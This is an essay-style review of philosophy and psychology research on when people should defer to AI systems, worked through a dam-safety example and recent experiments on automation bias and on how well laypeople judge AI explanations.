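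Lackey's main worry is blind deference. If a trusted pastor declares that women are morally inferior to men, preemption seems to require his follower to set aside all her evidence to the contrary. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, and answers that a patient would stop treating such a doctor as an authority. But Lackey points out that the patient has to weigh the advice against what she already knows to reach that conclusion.

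Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, since people can't dismiss an authority using reasons they have already set aside. He defends preemption by limiting it to reasons from the expert's own field. A layperson may still reject a verdict because most other experts disagree, because it contradicts itself, or because it conflicts with what another discipline has established.

He is also willing to accept some verdicts that sound absurd. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, the rope will stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people guess almost nothing. Anyone who dismissed experts whenever they made a claim that sounded absurd would miss some of the most useful things experts can tell them.

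Lackey also objects that preemption can entrench people in a corrupt community. Someone who grew up among white supremacists will judge who is trustworthy by standards she learned from them, and may conscientiously choose their leaders as her authorities. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities if an authority must really be better placed, though he admits that this doesn't help people choose the right authorities.

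Deference can also leave people without a way to notice that something has gone wrong. Someone who relies only on an authority has no need to collect other evidence or listen to opposing views. If they later lose faith in the authority, they have little left to judge by. The councillor, for example, has to keep walking along the dam to maintain her 60% record, even though the program's verdict always overrides hers.

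### Deferring to a machine

Lange asks whether this carries over to computers. AI Preemptionism is his name for the view that when a user recognises an AI system as an epistemic authority, its output should replace the user's own reasons. To decide which systems qualify, he borrows a definition from Jäger. An authority must be much better placed than you, so Jäger wouldn't normally count a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. It must also be able to help you reach the truth, and you must correctly believe that it can.

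Lange also draws on Rico Hauswald, who dropped the requirement that an authority have beliefs. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that, on Hauswald's account, an authority is anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should believe it. Bell objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on its age, and so reduces authority to reliability. That may not matter much to the council, which wants to know whether to believe the program, since tree rings are a good reason to believe a claim about a tree's age. Others reject the whole idea, including *Experts or Authorities* (2024), which denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise.

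Lange requires that the system stay accurate in its field over time, that people can keep checking its reliability, and that users can notice when they shouldn't rely on it. He thinks few current systems easily meet these requirements. Some medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing, because they do one narrow job and doctors can question odd results.

The case for preemption looks stronger for machines in some respects. Lange notes that they don't get tired and can improve faster than a person. He also says they work without social or economic pressure, but this is harder to accept because the firms that build them are under plenty of it. A program from a firm that sells dam repairs could be biased towards repairs even though the program itself has no financial stake.

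But Lange thinks the objections are stronger too:

- A machine with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Grundmann's argument for preemption relies on that assumption, and it would be false for a dam program that worked only from an old survey.
- Entrenchment is harder to escape when AI systems also select what people read and see, because the same systems then shape the evidence people would use to judge them.
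- Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, and others can often reconstruct their reasoning. Lange thinks machines lack these signs of failure. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for a bare output also gets no new reasons in return.

The last of these fits a risk score better than a chatbot. A chatbot does give reasons and can express doubt, although its written reasons may not be the ones behind its answer. Lange's comparison also leaves out an advantage of machines. People can easily test a program on the same thousand old cases every time it changes, which they can't do with a human engineer whenever her methods change. A machine's mistakes may therefore be easier than a person's to find across many cases, but harder to spot in the single case that matters to the council.

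### The total evidence view

Lange concludes that a machine's output should contribute to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
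- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. Lange expects this to keep human experts in practice, because they have to watch for the exceptions.

Lange's rule is closer to Grundmann's limited preemption than the names suggest. Both would have the council defer in ordinary cases, and both make exceptions for questions outside the source's field and for evidence the source lacks. When a user should simply defer, the rule also doesn't set her confidence at 93% in one case and 86% in another, which was the one practical difference in the dam example. When an exception applies, the rule doesn't specify how far she should reduce her confidence. If the councillor's opinion rests on a wet patch that the survey missed, she should reconsider, but with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 she should still accept the program's verdict. The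 council therefore needs the arithmetic of the total evidence view as well as Lange's list of exceptions.

Lackey goes further and says people should treat every expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence rather than an instruction. She adds that laypeople who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better. Choosing on that basis may work for a hospital's ethics consultant, who needs to help a family think through a decision, but it is risky for chatbots, because a developer can train a chatbot to be clear and patient without making it more accurate.

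### Trust without understanding

Preemption and the total evidence view both assume that a judge can have good reason to trust a program whose workings she doesn't understand. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) defends this assumption for computer simulations. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys' idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified, and it is essentially opaque if no human could know them. Most simulations are essentially opaque because they have too many steps for anyone to know. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* discusses the claim that many widely used AI applications are also opaque to us.

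If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could hardly believe any simulation. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion with a theory from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to making espresso. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Computational reliabilism applies the theory to computers, so a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

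They describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with the world. For a dam program, validation could mean comparing predicted water pressures with readings from gauges.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result.
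- **A history of use.** Techniques carry a record of past successes and failures from one program to the next.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the assumptions are sensible and the results fall in a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness, the agreement of different models. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that 5 to 10% more of the population would be affected. Because both used the same starting conditions, their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions. This is the problem of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several sources tend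 to make together.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI. The evidence for a program's reliability is different when the program isn't a simulation. A risk score fitted to the records of past dams doesn't solve equations for how water moves through soil, so it can't be verified against a physical theory. Its reliability then depends more on validation and on the history of use.

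The main criticism is that the tests need justifying too. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of neighbourhood segregation that begins by placing people at random. If the random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the simulation is. Someone therefore has to check the generator, and then whatever they used to check it. Goldman's theory stops this regress because it requires a process to be reliable but doesn't require anyone to show that it is.

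Durán and Formanek think a researcher can know something by relying on a reliable simulation, but that she has to give reasons if she claims that a test of the simulation is reliable. They think this matches what scientists do, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why scientists spend so much effort on testing. They admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

The regress objection is that any test of a program's reliability relies on something else that also needs checking. People face the same problem when they use their memory to check their memory. In practice, a test is useful if it relies on something easier to check than the program, such as a pressure gauge. Comparing a program's predictions with outcomes therefore does more to answer the objection than comparing one opaque program with another.

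### What deference needs to get started

Goldman's theory is less helpful to a council that has to choose what to believe. Even if one of two programs that give opposite verdicts is reliable, the council needs a justified belief that this program is reliable on this question before deferring to it. How a non-expert could form such a belief is partly a factual matter, but the program's own assurance isn't enough, since an unreliable program could give the same assurance.

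*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension in the preemptionist view, which seems to ask people to weigh evidence carefully when choosing a source and then to stop weighing it and believe what the source says. The tension is milder if the two steps use different evidence. The council can study the program's record on other dams, where the outcomes are known, and still set aside its own untrained opinion about this one.

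The program's record also has to cover the right kind of question. A program that is right about 90% of modern concrete dams may be no better than a coin toss on old earth ones. If the council thinks the program is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate on old earth dams, it should expect the program to be right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, the councillor's agreement would then raise the probability that the verdict is true to 78%, and her disagreement would lower it to 61%. Both figures are well below the 90% the council needs before it acts, so here its doubts about the program matter much more than whether it preempts or weighs.

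## The case for withholding belief, and what it costs

A council that doubts its program could decline to believe the verdict, and two separate arguments support doing so. The councillors may find bad arguments as convincing as good ones, and the program may not be the kind of thing a person can defer to.

### Ignoring convincing arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the skill of believing arguments would be a disaster for most people. A friend had complained to him that many people lack this basic skill, since they hear a valid argument and still reject its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first but changed his mind a few hours later.

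Alexander was thinking partly of his own reading. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found the case so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He broke this cycle by reading other cranks, who traced Noah's Flood variously to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization and giant waves from a meteor strike. These theories contradicted one another, yet all of them seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he accepts what professors of archaeology believe.

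Alexander ignores unorthodox histories because he finds false ones as convincing as true ones, which is the case described earlier where the likelihood ratio is 1. He could discover this by comparing rival histories, without learning any archaeology. The councillors could do the same by having a program write forty pages arguing that the dam is safe. If they find both documents convincing, they know that at least one false conclusion has convinced them.

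But the rule is to ignore only the argument. The program's record is separate evidence, and the flag still raises the probability of danger from 10% to 33%. A councillor who says that you can prove anything with arguments, and goes back to 10%, is ignoring the flag as well. Alexander himself overstates the rule when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that an unorthodox historian was right, because an argument that is no evidence either way is no reason to lower a probability to zero.

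Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, and sets it aside only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people with less education should be more guarded, because any politician or swindler could otherwise argue them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, but he notes that this can mean rejecting true claims, since "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. He is glad that some people never learn this helplessness. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only people who can discover that a belief everybody holds is wrong.

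One of his readers, a law student, offered a case where resisting arguments turned out well. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilization law. The student thought the law's supporters had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons, and the student thought he was wrong about everything else. The student acknowledged that Butler may just have been lucky.

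Alexander doesn't really withhold belief about ancient history, since he refuses one kind of evidence but defers to the professors. This works because agreement among archaeology professors is good evidence. He says doctors similarly ignore exciting new studies until organisations that review the evidence have assessed them. A council can also defer to a dam inspectorate, if there is one. *Dangers of deference* (2022) describes a drawback of beliefs acquired this way. They come without the details that led the expert to them, so the people who hold them can't update them correctly when new evidence arrives. A councillor who believes the dam is safe because an inspector said so won't know whether a wet patch should change her mind.

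### Whether a machine can be an expert

The argument about the program would apply even if the councillors were excellent judges of arguments. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine say in *Experts or Authorities* that expertise requires understanding. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, explain this requirement as the ability to recognise that a claim is true, appreciate why its truth matters and act on it. Ferrario and his co-authors think AI systems can do none of these things, so high accuracy doesn't make them experts and nobody has a duty to defer to them.

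They do think that a person who has mastered such a system can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. The council could then defer to an engineer who uses the dam program well, even if it couldn't defer to the program itself. A summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds that AI alone can have a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

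Kerasidou and Kerasidou reach a similar conclusion about medicine without relying on claims about a machine's mind. They borrow from the philosopher Dylan Popowicz the idea that a doctor's authority comes from the method behind her opinion. In medicine, people form hypotheses about causes and test them, while machine learning finds correlations in large datasets and has no way to check its outputs against anything else. As long as the aim of medicine is to know why something is so as well as what is so, they argue, AI should be a tool under the authority of medical practice. Some mathematicians also want reasons, and withhold belief from proofs that nobody has read.

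One objection, from A. J. London, is that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works, so they could also rely on a program they can't explain. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medical researchers try to close such gaps, for example with randomised trials, rather than accept them. The reply is weaker than it looks, because a randomised trial can show that lithium works without showing how. Researchers can run the same kind of trial on a diagnostic program, by comparing patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't.

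Causes do matter once the council has to act. A correct verdict of "unsafe" justifies spending money on the dam, but somebody has to know what is wrong with it before a builder can decide whether to drain the embankment or flatten its slope.

Boisseau (2026) argues in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* that although human experts and AI systems are both opaque to some degree, this doesn't make them the same sort of black box or entitle them to the same blind trust. This counters the argument that a patient who trusts a specialist without seeing how she reaches a diagnosis may trust an opaque program in the same way. In a lecture, Boisseau also objected to describing these systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses", which already treats them as experts.

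Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, which it might be without expertise, not to prove that AI is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that AI may be a new case that belongs to both. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had noted that AI used in science has features of each, and argued that scientists' grounds for relying on it are new too.

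A machine might also not qualify as a witness. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the widely held view that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as a commitment. Someone who says the dam is unsafe takes on a duty to defend the claim and act consistently with it, and others can blame them if they were careless. A program can't take on that duty, so on this view it never asserts anything, and its output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until a person vouches for it.

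Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot isn't telling anyone anything, but Brandom accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. This matters a great deal to the council, which could make the same inference from a flag. Sparrow and Flenady agree that a person with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it prove reliable over time, even without a full explanation of how it works. So they too accept a track record as enough, provided a suitable person has observed it and will answer for it.

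### Who can be questioned, and who answers for mistakes

If philosophers settled that the dam program was an instrument, its flag would be just as good evidence as before. Lack and colleagues suggest testing whether a technology's authority is legitimate by asking whether people sufficiently understand what it can and can't do. The council could apply this test without deciding whether the program understands anything.

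The dispute matters more for what the council can do with a verdict it doubts. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the argument that two equally experienced doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning and find each other's blind spots, whereas an algorithm can't adequately justify its reasoning. The argument applies better to a bare risk score than to a chatbot, which can at least answer questions.

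The council can also test a program by changing its inputs. It can lower the water level in the survey data by two metres, run the program again and see whether the flag disappears. An engineer who has already given an opinion can't judge the case afresh, but she can say whether she noticed the wet patch, and she can go back and look. Rerunning the program won't help with the wet patch if the program has no input for it.

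Sparrow and Flenady's argument also has practical force because somebody has to answer for mistakes. An engineer who signs a report can lose her licence if she was careless, so she has a reason to check it, and her signature is some evidence that the verdict is right. The council should therefore ask the firm who will sign for the program's verdict. If nobody will, the firm may have reason to doubt the program, or its lawyers may just be cautious. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against making people responsible for output they could not check, which could easily happen to a junior engineer told to sign forty pages. Some courts have refused to accept computer output that nobody could question.

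### What takes the place of the verdict

Withholding belief still amounts to a decision. While the council makes up its mind, the reservoir stays full, just as it would if the council had decided that the dam was safe.

The council shouldn't believe that the dam is unsafe anyway, because the chance is only 33%. But it may still have good reason to repair the dam. Suppose that repairs cost £2 million and always work, and that an unsafe dam left alone will eventually fail and do £10 million of damage. Of the 27 dams that the program flagged, 9 were unsafe. Suppose also that an engineer can determine whether a dam is unsafe for £100,000.

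| Response to all 27 flags | Repairs and inspections | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | £0 | £90 million | £90 million |
| Repair every flagged dam | £54 million | £0 | £54 million |
| Inspect, then repair the unsafe ones | £20.7 million | £0 | £20.7 million |

Suspending judgement is the best of these responses if it means hiring an engineer, and the worst if it means doing nothing. Even then, a dam might fail before the engineer arrives. With these figures, inspection would still be cheaper than repairing everything if four of the nine unsafe dams failed during the wait, but not if five did. The people living below the dams would probably not accept that trade-off, but the council could reduce the risk by lowering the water while it waits.

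Often no better evidence is available in time, so declining to believe a program means relying on a person's judgement. Psychologists have compared the two for over seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those from a formula or table, on questions such as which patients would improve or which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate.

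Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, covered 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in only 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview information. In many of the other studies the two were about equally accurate, so preferring a person's judgement often doesn't reduce accuracy. But it seldom improves accuracy much, and formulas are usually cheaper.

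Meehl knew that a formula could miss something decisive. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the formula. This is Lange's exception for evidence that a system didn't consider. It raises the same difficulty as the councillor who felt sure about 20 dams, because people who look for such exceptions tend to find too many.

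### The 2026 hurricane season

Those studies mostly used simple formulas. The 2026 hurricane season tested a modern AI model against some of the best forecasters in the world. Google DeepMind's model learns patterns from past weather rather than solving the equations of atmospheric physics as conventional models do. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through early September, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' tracks by as much as 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most lead times the year before. Google DeepMind (2026) reports a gain of about a day over earlier models, with three-day forecasts as good as their two-day ones.

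Forecasters cannot say why DeepMind's hurricane model works. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". But a forecaster who refused to use the model until someone could explain it would have had to rely on worse ones. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that when Hurricane Isaias approached the Gulf coast in October, the main physics-based models put its landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and it came closest to the right location. Anyone in the Florida Panhandle who planned an evacuation around the better-understood models could have started a day late.

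The official forecasters have used DeepMind's model since 2025 and blend it with others, so they did not withhold belief in this way. The 30% gap is therefore between the model and people who could see its output. Part of the gap may be deliberate. Lowry explains that the Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't plan an evacuation around a track that swings back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's track had smaller errors overall but jumped about, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

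The model's advantage is also limited to predicting where storms go. Through early September, it was only as good as the official forecasts at predicting how strong they get, and KJZZ reports that the Center's blend did better on Isaias. A European AI model that had looked almost as promising in 2025 was worse at predicting strength than a simple average of past storms. The forecasters know this because they can check every model against each storm within days. The council's program may have no such track record, since few dams fail and an unsafe one can stand for decades.

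### Abandoning good programs and following bad ones

People who can see a program's record don't always use it well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make the same kind of forecast. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. Participants lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

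If a program is right about 90% of dams, a council that drops it after one false alarm has learned almost nothing new about it. The mistake would matter more if it revealed a fault hidden by the program's overall record, such as poor performance on earth dams.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and don't think the task calls for attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise they tend to prefer a person. This suggests that a council might readily accept a program's calculations and still feel that its own dam is a special case.

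The opposite mistake is automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

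Training people to use AI doesn't reliably stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice available. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors with sound advice.

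For the council, automation bias is most dangerous when the program has passed the dam. Only 1.4% of the dams it passes are unsafe, which makes it easy to ignore a wet patch spreading below the embankment. If such patches are ten times as common on unsafe dams as on safe ones, and the program hasn't taken this one into account, the probability that the dam is unsafe rises to 12%, which is higher than it was before anyone ran the program.

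People may be less averse to a program if they can adjust its output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even when the experimenters allowed only very small changes. The participants' forecasts also improved as a result. A yes-or-no verdict on a dam leaves no room for small changes, but a council working with probabilities could let a councillor who has inspected the dam adjust the program's 33% by a few points without letting her overrule it.

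## Can non-experts tell a sound machine argument from an unsound one?

How far the forty pages should move the councillors from 33% depends on how often people like them believe sound arguments and how often they believe unsound ones. The 80% and 70% rates in the dam example were guesses. Since 2025, several research groups have measured such rates by showing people a mix of right and wrong machine answers and recording which ones they believed.

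### Readers who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in much the same position as the council. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI model's answers, four of them right and four wrong. The participants had studied these subjects at school, but few could solve the problems, and they had no other way to check the answers during the experiment. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

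One group of about 25 people saw only the answers. Four more groups of about the same size also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generated before it gave its answer
- a short summary of that trace
- a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, in which the second model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, with up to 250 words for each

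| Shown with the answer | Judgements correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 65% | 52% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 68% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Half the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. Readers who saw the trace were 60.4% accurate and accepted 76.0% of the right answers, so they rejected 44.8% of the wrong answers and accepted 55.2%.

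Guessing would give 50%, so even the best groups did only a little better than chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them and create false trust, but their figures don't show this for the traces. Compared with readers who saw only the answer, readers who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only two points more of the wrong ones. By another count in the paper, both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

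Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same limits.

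The samples are also small. Each group made at most 200 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference in accuracy between two groups is about ten points, and the largest difference is less than seven. Chance could also account for the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations on wrong answers. The exceptions are on right answers, where the trace and the one-sided explanation each raised acceptance by about 15 points, slightly more than chance would easily explain.

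Two findings hold up. Laypeople who can't check a hard technical answer judge it poorly whatever a machine shows them, and one-sided reasons make them accept more answers. The two-sided explanation is promising because it was the only one with which readers accepted clearly fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) mention earlier fact-checking research in which presenting the case for and against a claim seemed to reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it.

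Opposing reasons probably work better when they are specific. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the AI had correctly solved an integral, and the reasons against its answer were mostly things that could go wrong in any such calculation, such as a slip in one of the steps. Such doubts apply equally to right and wrong answers, so they may make a reader more cautious but don't help anyone tell the two apart. Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided one reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 7, so much of its effect may have been general caution.

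Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether they could solve each problem. When people thought they could solve it given more time, the two-sided explanation did best, with 64% of judgements correct. When people said they couldn't solve it, the trace did slightly better than the two-sided explanation, at 59% compared with 57%, and it also had the lowest false trust. With the answer alone, people in this second group were right 47% of the time. Councillors who know no soil mechanics are more like the second group, and there is little sign that the two-sided explanation works better than the trace for them.

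If the councillors judged the way these participants did, being convinced by a two-sided explanation would have a likelihood ratio of 68/47, or about 1.4, which would raise the probability of danger from 33% to 42%. The guess of 1.14 was slightly too low, but most of the councillors' evidence would still come from the program's record.

Using such judgements to overrule a good program would be a mistake, as the track record argument predicts. If a program is right 90% of the time, someone who accepted or rejected its verdicts at the same rates as the two-sided group would be right about 66% of the time. However, people would presumably accept more verdicts from a program they knew to be good.

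### Steps that readers can follow

People do far better when they understand the problem. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people, recruited in university classes, short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Each problem came with about four steps of AI reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions. When the reasoning was a plain sequence of steps, readers picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound versions. They were at least 20 times as likely to find no error when the reasoning was sound as when it was faulty, compared with 8 times for the imaginary engineer who read the dam report.

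The experiment probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each person saw the same problem in six formats, some with an error and some without, and could have found the mistake by comparing them. Each format also received at most 50 judgements, split between sound and flawed versions.

Even so, the format seems to have mattered. When the AI set out a plan and then followed it, readers found only 57% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the sound versions. This was the most popular format, though only 26% of participants chose it as their favourite. When the AI split the problem into smaller ones, readers found 90.5% of the planted errors but raised false alarms on 21% of the sound versions, the highest rate for any format. More participants chose this format than any other as the best for locating errors. A council that asked for the layout its members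 liked best could easily get one that made mistakes harder to find.

Some errors are hard to find even when the subject needs no special training. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable, and to say whether the reasoning contained an error. When it contained a contradiction, 69% reported an error, and when it contained an invented detail, 66% did. When the researchers had removed a necessary step, only 39% did. Among people who read sound reasoning, 15.5% reported an error.

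People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Those who noticed an error gave it 2.0. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may have thought the omitted steps too obvious to mention, so perhaps not every omission was a real flaw. But they found that omissions were the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

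An argument about the dam could be consistent and still leave out the old pipe that runs through the embankment. A councillor who looked for contradictions and false citations would find nothing wrong. Her best chance of noticing the gap would be to start from the town's own records and ask what the forty pages should have included.

Having another AI check the argument would only partly solve the problem. The six models in Park and colleagues' study caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. When the researchers told a model specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90% of them, but it also found fault with half of the sound reasoning.

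### Evidence beside the answer

A layperson who can't follow a technical argument can often still check a claim against the document it comes from. Irons and colleagues tested how well people do this, and whether an AI explanation is a good substitute. They gave 162 people facts, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened species. About 30% were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that a search program rated most relevant, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

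| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (derived) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The first three rows are the averages that Irons and colleagues report, and the last two follow from them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three kinds of help led to similar overall accuracy, with differences small enough to be due to chance, but people with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right answers and most of the wrong ones. Most answers were right, so accepting most of the wrong ones lowered their overall accuracy only a little. They were as confident as the other participants and put more trust in the AI that had supplied the facts.

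The experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage in one respect. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. The result therefore applies better to a supplier's defence of its own program than to an honest second opinion, and the dam program's forty pages are much closer to such a defence.

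For simple answers, such as the location of a study, the kind of help made no difference to accuracy. For answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the three passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People with only the passages tended to reject complex answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. Irons and colleagues looked at complexity after the fact, so they treat this result as preliminary. It is still a warning for the council, because a verdict on a dam combines many measurements, and a few extracts from the survey may not be enough to judge it.

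Explanations seem to do less harm when people also have the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to check, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open the two documents it based its verdict on. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

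One group saw only the AI's verdict and a certainty score, and used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts. A second group also saw an explanation of how the documents supported the verdict, and used 39.5%. A third, which saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, used 32%. These differences could be due to chance, so explanations tied to visible evidence did not measurably increase over-reliance. Across all three groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.

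Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them. Nearly two-thirds of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither, whereas hardly anyone clicks through from Google's AI summaries to the source. But Warren and colleagues had put the documents one click away in the same window and had asked people to judge the AI. Explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

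These experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on what it replaces. Palod and colleagues' participants had nothing else to judge by, and an explanation seems to have helped them slightly. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, participants given an explanation instead of the source missed far more errors than those given the source. When participants could see both, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment, the explanation made little difference to which verdicts they believed.

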